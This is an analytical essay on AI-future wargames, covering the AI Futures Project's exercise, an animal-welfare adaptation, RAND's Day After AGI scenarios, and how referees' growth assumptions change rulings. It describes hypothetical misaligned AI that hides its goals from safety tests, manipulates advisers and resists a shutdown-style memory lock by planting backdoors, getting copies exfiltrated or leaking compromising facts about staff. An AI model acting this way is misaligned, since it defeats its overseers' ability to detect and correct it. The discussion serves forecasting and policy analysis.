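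The facilitator also has to decide what a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with what its makers intended) can get away with. Adler points out that he isn't a superintelligence and that a real one would plan better than he does. If the facilitator judges his plan exactly as stated, the game will understate what such an AI could do, but if she credits him with his character's intelligence, she has to invent the missing part of the plan herself. Suppose he says that his AI will hide its goals from the company's safety tests, but doesn't say how. A facilitator who believes that superintelligent systems can fool any test will let this work. One who believes that testers have some advantages, such as being able to run the same system thousands of times, may ask for a method that he can't provide.

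In this exercise, the referee has to judge whether a much better plan exists that nobody in the room can think of, and her answer depends almost entirely on her prior beliefs about superintelligence. No military referee has quite this problem, because when a colonel plays a general, the referee can judge whether the colonel's plan would work.

### A worried president and a worried China

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, has played two variants of the exercise. In the first, which resembled a scenario called Plan A, the US executive was much more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one. It regarded both extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable,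 but the AIs won easily. Kwa played under a confidentiality rule and doesn't say which role he had.

The outcome of the first game depended heavily on the premise about the president. The United States had most of the computing power and could have kept racing, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of the United States to support it. If nobody was playing Brazil, that fear was the facilitator's ruling. A facilitator who expected middle-sized countries to play the great powers off against each other might have given China several allies and a better treaty. For the pause to hold, somebody also had to decide that the parties could detect cheating or wouldn't try it.

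In the second game, China put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power and could be ahead on safety, but it had nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that didn't care about the risk. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly by pressing for a deal early. He may be right, but with only nine months left, that would have had to work almost immediately.

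Several beliefs about AI also helped the AIs win. The AI character sought power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they looked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI would have avoided. AI systems were extremely persuasive before they were superhuman in other ways, so they could exploit conflicts among the people they advised. Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in these games. If the facilitator had let AI advisers sway a minister only occasionally, the AIs would have needed another way to win.

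The game also concentrated power in a few AI systems. Those running in OpenAI's data centres made up about a fifth of all AIs at first, and at one point more than half. The five largest groups with shared goals controlled about 90 per cent of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The game included smaller AIs, but they didn't change the outcome. One commenter on Kwa's account expected the real world to have thousands or millions of AIs with different goals, because their users would give them different instructions. In that world, an AI trying to rule might have faced far more rivals.

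Two games can't show that a worried US government saves the world and a worried Chinese government doesn't, because other things could also have changed between the games, including the players, the AI's goals and the facilitator's rulings. If half of all draws give the AI dangerous goals, two games will differ on that point half the time. Kwa's explanation, that China has less leverage because it has less computing power, is plausible without the games, which illustrate it well but add very little evidence for it.

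### The strike that stopped working

An adaptation of the exercise gives an unusually clear example of a capability announcement changing the value of a player's move. Sentient Futures' *AGI Animals Wargame* describes how an organisation concerned with animal welfare ran the exercise once unchanged and then wrote its own version. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played the new version in Warsaw in September 2025, in four rounds over three hours. The story began in January 2029, with China spreading an AI-controlled chicken farming system to parts of Africa.

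Animal-rights advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a leading AI company, and it briefly worked. After the second round, players learned that American laboratories had built AGI, which made the employees replaceable, and the US government ordered the company to fire them. The write-up concludes that technology workers lose their leverage once AGI arrives. In the game, they lost it because of when the announcement came and an assumption that AGI can immediately do everybody's job. If the announcement had come after the fourth round, the strike might have lasted to the end of the game.

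Sentient Futures also reports that all its runs moved towards war between the United States and China, and describes a short-lived agreement in Warsaw to pause AI. Although a separate group ran these games, they don't seem to be fully independent support for the original organisers' results. Sentient Futures adapted the organisers' exercise with their early guidance, and in its write-up it thanks Lifland and Jonas Vollmer, the AI Futures Project's chief operating officer, for help with the game. Its participants may also have brought similar expectations. To its credit, the group calls its starting forecast amateur and says the outcomes aren't a prediction.

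### The circularity objection

The AI Futures Project team expects AI to progress quickly, so they run games in which it does. Team members facilitate the games and use what they learn in their forecast, which then sets the starting point and pace of later games. When a critic doubts part of the forecast, the team can reply that events in their games went much the same way, but nothing in this process would correct their original belief if it was wrong.

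The AI Futures Project says that about 25 tabletop exercises informed the scenario, along with feedback from over 100 people. On its page about the organisation, it mentions "more than a dozen" exercises with "hundreds of different people", and separately says that the team has run the exercise over 30 times. These figures may come from different dates. At 8 to 14 players each, 25 games would have had 200 to 350 places, which fits "hundreds of different people" better than a dozen games would.

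The players and the reviewers also overlapped. Mowshowitz writes in a blog post, *AI 2027*, that he had played the wargame version and reviewed the website before publication. His comments were still worth having, but the games and the feedback weren't wholly independent checks.

The objection is right about the speed of AI progress. Suppose a reader gives fast progress a 40 per cent chance, then hears that nine games in ten ended in superintelligence. The reader should stay at 40 per cent, because the organisers had set the pace and the games would have ended that way whether real progress was going to be fast or slow.

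The games could provide some evidence about how governments behave, but the rulings can remove most of it. Suppose real officials are either alert or passive, and the players imitate them faithfully. Players imitating alert officials try to halt the race in 80 per cent of games, and players imitating passive ones in 40 per cent. If every attempt succeeded, a game without a halt would be three times as likely with passive officials as with alert ones (60 per cent against 20). Now suppose the facilitator lets only one attempt in ten succeed. The race then continues in 96 per cent of games with passive officials and 92 per cent with alert ones, so a continued race is almost no evidence of which kind of officials we have. An analyst would have to count the attempts instead, but the organisers' public summary reports only how games ended.

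### When the AI didn't fight back

An exchange after publication shows how people can bring the games into an argument about the forecast. In the scenario's hopeful ending, the company finds evidence against Agent-4, its most capable AI system, and a committee locks the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked why Agent-4 would let this happen, since it handled the company's cybersecurity and would probably know that people suspected it.

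Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He answered that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but poor at office politics, that the committee might act out of its sight, and that an early escape attempt would have been very risky. Dai replied that Agent-4 could take precautions that seemed less risky to him, such as planting a hidden way back into the network, letting a competitor steal a copy of it, or leaking embarrassing facts about the employees who wanted to slow down. He also asked how the company could plan, write and test the lock without its own security system noticing.

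Kokotajlo answered that none of this had happened in the wargames, though he allowed that "perhaps this is lack of imagination on the part of our players." He agreed that the strategies were plausible but thought the first two might be riskier than the third. He accepted that the third might make the hopeful ending less likely, and called the objection the best they had received so far.

The reply is weak evidence about Agent-4. The 25 games weren't fair trials, because people were playing the part of a system that is supposed to be much cleverer than people, and some games may never have reached the point where anyone caught the AI. Even in 25 fair trials, never seeing a strategy would be compatible with its occurring up to 11 per cent of the time, at the 95 per cent confidence level. As at Midway, referees couldn't correct for a move that no player made. Kokotajlo seems to have known this,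 since he raised the players' lack of imagination himself and didn't claim that the games settled the question.

The exchange also complicates the circularity objection. If players overlook strategies that a real superintelligence would find, the games make superintelligence look easier to control than it would be. That makes the hopeful ending more believable, so the exercise doesn't always reinforce its authors' worst fears. The facilitator's generosity to the AI could have the opposite effect, and nobody outside the games can say which effect is larger.

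### What the organisers can say in reply

The exercise's fast pace is a stated premise, so readers can allow for it. Adler tells his readers at the start of his story that the game takes its pace from the forecast, and the organisers explain why they start in April 2027. Kokotajlo has also encouraged people to write their own variants. The two that Kwa played departed from the organisers' expectations about governments, but both kept the late start.

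They also say that running the exercise has informed their own thinking, which suggests that the games don't all simply reproduce their story. The team has offered critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. These offers give outsiders a way to influence the team's views, but they don't remove the loop between those views and the exercise.

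Their best reply is that they didn't get the pace from the games. They separately forecast when AI would reach certain abilities and how fast it would improve after that. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue. An abandoned practice scenario used a simplified version of a takeoff model by Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI could speed up its own development. The authors also don't claim to know the year. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's post about the scenario, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and Kokotajlo has said that by then 2027 was the single most likely year in his forecast but earlier than his median. Comparing the scenario's predictions with what has happened since is a better test of the pace than any number of games.

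This reply answers the objection about speed but not the one about politics. FutureSearch helped on three subjects, none of which covers whether a president would nationalise a company, whether Beijing would accept inspectors, or whether a committee could lock an AI's memory in time. For questions like these, the authors had their own judgement, their reviewers and the games. The games therefore matter most to the forecast on political questions, where the facilitator has the most freedom and the fewest outside checks.

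A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog complains that the scenario hasn't been through traditional peer review. Reviewers might well have improved the models of AI progress, but they could have done little about the games without a list of rulings.

### Which uses survive

The exercise still works fairly well as a rehearsal. Past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A congressional staff member who has had 30 minutes to respond to a simulated theft of an AI model may be better prepared for a real one. She should also play a slower version, or one in which the AI turns out to be harmless. Otherwise she may come to assume that real events will follow the facilitator's timetable.

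The exercise can also show how people behave in the situation it sets up, as long as the write-up includes what the facilitator told them. When the organisers say that something "sometimes" or "always" happens, readers shouldn't turn that into a probability, because how often it happens depends on the starting position, the list of AI values and the facilitator's habits as well as on the players.

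Some ideas from the games can be checked afterwards without relying on the rulings. In Kwa's second game, missiles destroyed data centres containing much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan even more important because it makes most of the advanced chips. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds four a month. If an attack leaves only 20 units, one month's production rises from 4 per cent of the total to 20 per cent. The facilitator may have been wrong to let the missiles through, but the arithmetic would be the same if the old chips had lost their value for another reason, such as a new kind of AI that needed different hardware. Kwa's point about safety tests can also be checked. A company can find out whether its tests would catch an AI that seeks power politely, without believing that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2027.

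## RAND's Day After AGI exercises: scripted crises and a facilitator in role

One way to prevent a facilitator's rulings from distorting an exercise is to have no rulings. In the Day After AGI series, run by the American policy research organisation RAND, participants discuss an AI emergency and recommend a response, but nobody decides whether the response works. Although the series has no referee in the usual sense, the beliefs of the people who write the script, chair the discussion and analyse the results can still bias it.

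### A meeting that ends in advice

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format of the exercises, which last two hours and need no preparation. Ten to 16 participants usually play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator chairs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. Participants speak for the office they hold in the game but needn't imitate any real officeholder.

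In the first turn, an expert briefs the committee on the crisis and answers questions, and the members discuss options that their imaginary staffs have prepared. In the second turn, the expert reports that the crisis has worsened or taken an unexpected direction, and the committee discusses what to do now. The facilitator then asks the members what they think of their first response. Some groups also "backcast", working backward to what could have prevented the crisis.

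Smith and colleagues call the scenario "predeveloped" and describe no step at which anyone decides whether the president takes the first turn's advice or works out what it achieved. A committee that wants to send the navy towards Taiwan apparently faces the same second turn as one that wants to telephone Beijing.

That leaves very little to adjudicate apart from the expert's answers, which can act as small rulings. For example, a participant might ask whether cutting the power to a data centre would stop an AI agent. If the expert replies that copies are probably running elsewhere, the group may drop the option before anyone recommends it.

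Will Startin, the Navy game designer, held that players' decisions in a game have to affect events. By that test RAND's exercises are not games, though RAND calls them that. Because the players' decisions do not affect events, hardly any of those decisions can be a reaction to a ruling, which is an advantage.

RAND builds the exercises around crises because, Smith and colleagues argue, the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the US government to deal with mainly in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. Rich Girven of RAND describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises are meant to show what officials would need to know in such a crisis, which capabilities they would want, and which plans, or "playbooks", should be written beforehand.

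RAND's Day After format predates its AGI exercises. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a 1995 exercise about cyberattacks during a conflict between Iran and the United States, and says that researchers had already used the format to study nuclear proliferation. They ran the 1995 exercise six times in five months, changing it as they went, to refine their ideas about a poorly understood kind of war.

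The AGI series is much larger. In October 2025 Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 or 14 people per two-hour run. Two later RAND reports each cover 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on games played between June 2025 and February 2026, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Adding the two counts would probably include some games twice, because both reports include a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's web page *"Day After" AGI Games* refers to "hundreds" of simulations without giving a total.

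### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. It opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack on the United States. The attack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. The committee has to advise the president even though the government doesn't know who is responsible.

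A week later in the scenario, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems around the world and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

Fifty people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between groups. The third had 11 analysts and one official, while the fourth consisted of 11 officials.

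In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, participants might want China to join a broad coalition against the terrorists. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so participants put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening defences for military communications.

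Smith and colleagues often say in how many runs a subject came up.

| What participants raised | Runs, out of four |
|---|---|
| Who was behind the attack | 4 |
| Whether more attacks would follow | 4 |
| Shutting down infected machines, and whether the government could | 4 |
| Ways to attack the rogue AI | 4 |
| Backup systems for essential services | 4 |
| Cooperation with other countries, including China | 4 |
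| How the public would react | 2 |
| Risks of shutdown switches to security and civil rights | 2 |
| Communications that the AI could not compromise | 1 |

In all four runs, participants recommended responses that required the government to coordinate with companies, foreign partners and civil society on a large scale. Participants in only one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so ordinary channels would be unreliable. A referee would probably have told the other three groups that their calls weren't getting through, forcing them to reconsider. The exercises had no referee, so plans with this serious flaw were treated no differently at the end of the session.

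Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say that its list of capabilities isn't exhaustive. They mention in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the staff options between runs to sharpen the discussion, which makes the four runs a little less comparable. For example, if the first group spent a long time on shutdowns and the team then wrote a clearer shutdown option, later groups would be more likely to discuss shutdowns too.

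### What the script decides in advance

Some scripted premises have the same effect as a referee's rulings. In Robot Insurgency, the agents spread around the world in the second turn whatever the committee recommended in the first. A group that had advised a rapid shutdown of vulnerable systems could easily conclude that shutdowns come too late. If a referee had heard that advice and announced that the agents had spread regardless, anyone could have asked why the shutdown failed. With a script, that question has no answer, because nobody considered that particular shutdown.

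*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises that show this more plainly. They used the Day After method with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the first turn, criminals were carrying out cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, and the officials had some leverage over the company that made it. The second turn introduced an equally capable competitor with few safeguards. Anyone could download and run this open-weight model, so leverage over FlowGPT's maker no longer helped. An official could come away believing that regulating a single developer is pointless. That may be true, but the scenario made it true in this exercise however well the officials regulated FlowGPT's maker.

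The script also sets how strong the AI is compared with everything else. Smith and colleagues set their exercises 12 to 18 months ahead and tell participants to assume that technology and world politics haven't changed much, and that known weaknesses are about as bad as they are today. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents can therefore overrun the world's infrastructure while the government defends itself with roughly the tools of 2025. Real progress might be that lopsided, but an AI industry that could build such agents could probably also build better defences, and banks and power companies might have bought them. In every run some participants argued that defending against AI attacks would require AI, which suggests that they noticed the gap. Many participants' conclusion that current capabilities would be insufficient partly reflects the script's assumptions.

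A script can also push players towards a particular action. The newsletter post *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario. In the scenario, China has built an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs weaknesses in software, and American spies start losing their long-standing access to Chinese networks. Many participants wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access before it vanished, and several put this in "use-it-or-lose-it" terms. The reaction is plausible and worth knowing about, but the script encouraged it by making the access disappear gradually but soon. If the access had disappeared overnight, there would have been nothing left to use, and if it had been disappearing over five years, the committee could have waited for better intelligence.

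The absence of consequences may also have made participants bolder. In a game with rulings, a committee that sabotages a Chinese AI system has to deal with China's response. Here the participants knew that China might retaliate, but they would not face retaliation for their own decision. This matters less in the first turn, because a real committee also gives its first advice without knowing the consequences, than in the second, when a real committee would be living with what it had done.

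These effects are the same for every group given the same script. Dropping rulings therefore removes the referee's noise but leaves the designers' bias in place, as a fixed combat table would. RAND publishes a summary of each script, so readers can see the main assumptions and object to them, which is more than most free games offer.

### A script with the answer left out

Two Moonshots leaves its central question open, unlike Robot Insurgency, where the script eventually tells participants who attacked them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs in which US intelligence first learns that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

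Participants had to judge for themselves whether China could keep to its timetable, whether the company's claim was true, and how much being first would matter. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to cut short its normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed up the United States. Those who stressed safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

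In Intelligence Rising or the AI Futures Project's exercise, the facilitator or the rules would have had to settle much of this. A facilitator who believed in a lasting first-mover advantage would have given the winner one, and the record would have shown a country that won because it raced. In Two Moonshots, a participant holds that belief, and Predd and colleagues report it next to the recommendation it led to. The best argument for dropping rulings is that the experts' disagreement about takeoff speed and its effects then becomes part of the exercise's findings, instead of being hidden in one person's decisions about what happens next.

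It works only where the script leaves the question open. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another scenario, which left it partly open. An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The 119 participants still disagreed about whether AI was a "game changer" for biological threats or merely made existing ones worse, but in the script an AI had already helped to cause a pandemic. They named better biological surveillance and early warning as their highest priority. Public health experts have asked for that for decades, so it may well be right, but participants who had just heard about an outbreak were likely to want earlier warning of one.

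### The questions the chair asks

Smith and colleagues define the facilitator's job as drawing out responses and discussion. Because time is short, doing that job can also affect how much discussion each subject gets. If briefings and the chair's own remarks take up 30 minutes of the two hours, a committee of 12 or 13 people has about seven minutes each for both turns together. The committee may spend a quarter of an hour on a subject the chair takes up and a single sentence on one she lets pass.

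Two chairs could open the first turn of Robot Insurgency differently. One might ask how certain the committee must be before the president accuses China, which would lead to a long discussion of evidence and deterrence. The other might ask what the government should do tonight whoever is responsible, which would lead to a list of no-regret measures. A real National Security Advisor might ask either question, but a reader comparing the notes might think that the two groups had different priorities.

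Some of this steering is part of the design. The briefing invited participants to consider who had carried out the attack, how to respond and how to prevent another. The report's first key takeaway is that attribution "emerged" as a key need. Participants may well have cared about it anyway, since it is hard to retaliate against an unknown enemy. But the script had withheld the attacker's name and the organisers had asked about it, so every group was very likely to discuss it. The way participants' advice split according to the suspect is a better finding, because the organisers had not asked them to disagree about China.

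Subjects that came up in only some runs are harder to interpret. Two groups discussed the public's reaction and two apparently did not. The members may have had different interests, or one chair may have asked about panic while another moved on. A real National Security Advisor also steers meetings, so having the facilitator play that role is realistic but makes her influence harder to notice. Participants who would object to a referee's ruling are unlikely to object when the chair turns the discussion to China.

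### How a discussion becomes a finding

A notetaker records each session under three headings: key issues, capabilities and playbooks. The notes cover both what participants say they need and what their discussion implies they need. RAND analysts who watched the exercise then review the notes for what the groups had in common.

The headings make it possible to compare 50 sessions, but some kinds of opinion fit them better than others. If a participant says that the government needs a team to examine rogue AI models, the notetaker can record that as a capability. It is harder to file the view that no government team could ever keep up and that the money would be better spent on hospitals. The notetaker might enter it as a demand for backup systems in health care, which isn't quite what the participant meant.

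The analyst also decides what a discussion "implies". In Robot Insurgency, participants said they needed to understand the AI. Smith and colleagues infer that government needs to capture and study AI models rapidly, perhaps with help from AI companies. Another analyst could have inferred that companies should have to hand over technical details before releasing a model. Both inferences are reasonable, but they would lead to different laws.

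The shorter the summary, the easier it is to mistake a scenario's premises for findings. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games in which China exploits Americans' grievances about AI and job losses before attacking AI infrastructure. One of its takeaways is that players "found" that hostile narratives succeed because their audiences already distrust government and AI companies. But the script supplied both the campaign and the grievances, so the games can show only that players believed this, or at least said so. The report on economic and societal impacts similarly warns that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government now has. RAND introduces the whole series as showing futures in which AGI advances "outpace governance", so this conclusion nearly restates the scenarios.

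Disagreement can disappear in the same way. Predd and colleagues usefully set out which beliefs went with which recommendations, but the published summary doesn't give the size of each camp. Its wording would be the same whether six of 12 participants favoured an understanding with China or only one did. The Robot Insurgency report is more exact in places. For instance, it records that two groups couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, and it gives the reasons on both sides.

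### What more runs would add

Running one script with many groups can show which reactions are stable. If only half of all possible groups would raise a subject, four groups out of four would still raise it about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴), and ten out of ten about once in a thousand. The four Robot Insurgency groups were also quite different from one another, so when a committee of officials and a committee made up almost entirely of analysts both want to cooperate with China against a rogue AI, that reaction probably doesn't depend on who attended.

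No number of runs can show that the cooperation would work. If a hundred committees recommended a back channel to Beijing, we would know that Americans in this crisis want to talk to China, but not whether China would answer, or whether the two governments could stop the agents if it did. Smith and colleagues blur this distinction in a footnote, where they say that enough runs will let researchers make judgements about the best policies for governments. The runs could show which policies experienced people favour, but not whether those policies are the best ones.

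RAND's plan for the next exercises is more promising. The researchers may give some groups the ability to trace the attack quickly and see what changes. If those groups stop preparing for a conflict with China, that would be good evidence that fast attribution alters what officials advise. It wouldn't show whether anyone can build such a capability, since the capability would be written into the script.

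Most of this is no great problem for RAND's stated purpose. Officials who spend two hours discovering that they don't know which systems they could switch off have learned something useful, whatever anyone believes about superintelligence, and they can go back to their departments and find out. But Girven also hopes the simulations will help governments stress-test assumptions and design measures that hold up under uncertainty. Testing whether a measure holds up requires a referee to decide how the AI, the company or the Chinese government responds.

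## How the same move fares under referees with different beliefs

RAND never asks anyone in its exercises to rule on whether a plan works. A referee who does make that ruling needs a belief about how fast AI improves, and well-informed people disagree widely about that. The game below is invented, but its growth rates come from published measurements.

### One research project and three referees

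A company's best AI system begins the game with a time horizon of 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate. A year later, the player running the company asks it to find a cheaper way to train the next model, a research project that would take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. The referee must decide whether the project succeeds.

The referee first needs to know how far the time horizon has grown in that year. Most such figures come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. With a doubling time of d days, a 16-hour horizon grows in a year to 16 × 2^(365/d) hours. That is 58 hours for a slow referee who uses 196 days, 128 hours for a middle referee who uses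 four months, and 275 hours for a fast referee who uses 89 days.

She then has to turn a time horizon into a chance of success. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which success becomes gradually less likely as tasks get longer. Two points fix how steep it is. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50 per cent success, and the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), gives 4 hours at 80 per cent. If the 80 per cent horizon is always a quarter of the 50 per cent one, the curve reduces to

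chance of success = H / (H + L),

where H is the 50 per cent horizon and L is the length of the project. The slow referee then gives the project a 27 per cent chance, the middle referee 44 per cent and the fast referee 63 per cent. If each simply announces the likelier outcome, the project fails under the first two and succeeds under the fast one. The ruling flips at a doubling time of 110 days, so the middle referee would only have to shorten hers by 12 days to change her answer.

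None of the referees is being careless. The slow and fast referees take their figures from the same METR table and differ only in how far back they look.

### What happens in the next turn

Suppose a successful project doubles the company's time horizon on top of the usual growth. A year later, the player assigns the AI a second project that requires 1,000 hours of skilled work, or about six months. The table assumes that the second project depends on the first.

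| | Slow referee | Middle referee | Fast referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 196 days | 4 months | 89 days |
| Time horizon after one year | 58 hours | 128 hours | 275 hours |
| Chance that the 160-hour project succeeds | 27% | 44% | 63% |
| Time horizon after two years, if it did | 423 hours | 2,048 hours | 9,425 hours |
| Chance that the 1,000-hour project then succeeds | 30% | 67% | 90% |
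| Chance that both succeed | 8% | 30% | 57% |

The fast referee gives the first project slightly more than twice the slow referee's odds, and gives the pair of projects seven times the slow referee's odds. The gap widens because the two time horizons have grown at different rates for another year. The bonus for success narrows the gap, since the slow referee's low odds have more room to rise. Without the bonus, the fast referee would give the pair about 11 times the slow referee's odds.

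The other players then react to different events. Under the fast referee, the US president probably learns that a company has automated six months of research, and may send inspectors or try to take over the company. Under the slow referee, the president hears about an expensive failure and turns to something else.

### A ruler that ends at 16 hours

METR's measurements stop being reliable at about the point where this game begins. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of the 31 tasks in its January set that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. Every value in the table after the starting one is therefore extrapolated.

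The starting value is also uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the middle referee kept her four-month doubling time, she would give the 160-hour project a 20 per cent chance if the invented game started at the low end of that interval and a 77 per cent chance if it started at the high end. That gap is wider than the one between the slow and fast referees, so disagreement about what AI can do today can affect a ruling more than disagreement about how fast it is improving.

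The choice of tasks also affects the rate. When METR revised its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because older models scored lower on the new tasks and some recent ones scored higher. In the game, that revision alone would raise the project's chance from 32 to 41 per cent.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the fastest rate. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. In Anthropic's account, its models went from about four minutes in March 2024 to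 an hour and a half a year later, which covers most of that easier range. Some of the speed since 2024 may have come from crossing that range, and the fast referee can't count on the same help for projects that take weeks.

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

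### What kind of project is it?

Those results suggest that the referee should ask whether a computer could check the project's result before she looks at any growth rate. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small AI training program run faster. Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times, while a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Even the fast referee may be too cautious about a project of that sort, but the slow referee may be too generous if the company wants its AI to choose the most promising direction for next year's research.

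A check also lets the company try repeatedly. At the slow referee's 27 per cent, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success more than 95 per cent of the time. The true figure would be lower because real attempts aren't independent: a model that makes a mistake on a problem will tend to repeat it. Without a reliable check, the company couldn't tell which of the ten reports to believe.

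This partly answers Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a 50 per cent success rate gives no information about reliability. On the curve used here, an AI with a 16-hour horizon at 50 per cent success has a horizon of about 50 minutes at 95 per cent. A player who wants the AI to run a power grid needs the 95 per cent figure, but the 50 per cent figure may be enough for a player who wants a faster training program.

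METR's tasks are also tidier than a company's work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges: a computer can score every task, no other agents interfere, resources seldom run short, and few tasks punish mistakes. A secret project in a race between two governments would probably differ from METR's tasks in all these ways.

Naam has tried to measure the difference using what AI companies publish about their own work. After adjusting for badly specified tasks and faulty tools, he estimates that AI systems at OpenAI complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting about 16 minutes, while those at Google do so for tasks lasting about nine minutes. On the same curve, the OpenAI systems would complete 50 per cent of tasks lasting about an hour. With a four-month doubling time, that hour would grow to 8.5 hours after a year, and the 160-hour project would have a 5 per cent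 chance of success.

The two sets of hours aren't quite comparable, though. METR counts the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the player meant METR's kind of hours, the company's specialist might finish the project in 16 hours, and Naam's figures would give it a 35 per cent chance. An organiser could prevent this misunderstanding by writing on the project card whose hours it lists.

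### When AI speeds up AI research

All three referees assume a constant doubling time. Someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks each doubling will take less time than the last, because better AI systems do more of the research. Suppose one referee thinks each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, another thinks each takes 10 per cent more, and both start from a doubling time of four months.

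After a year, the two referees' rulings hardly differ. The accelerating referee puts the AI's time horizon at about 169 hours and gives the 160-hour project a 51 per cent chance, while the slowing referee puts it at 107 hours and gives the project 40 per cent. After two years, their figures for the time horizon are about 6,700 hours and 490 hours. The accelerating referee's assumption implies infinitely many doublings within 40 months. She would presumably stop believing the arithmetic before then, but it explains why her games end in superintelligence and her colleague's don't. An organiser who compared only their opening-turn rulings would conclude that they roughly agreed.

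Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the conditions under which the accelerating referee would be right. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that would keep speeding up even if a company's human staff and computing power stopped growing, and ask when it would happen. Their basic model has two feedback loops. In the first, past improvements in algorithms make further ones easier or, more often, harder to find. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find the next improvement.

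The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and C the capability of the AI. Progress accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past improvements, and the product is the loop through the AI. With invented values of 0.4 for the first term, 0.8 for the effect of capability on research and 0.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, the total is 0.8, so progress slows if nothing else grows. If the effect of capability on research doubles to 1.6, the total rises to 1.2 and progress accelerates.

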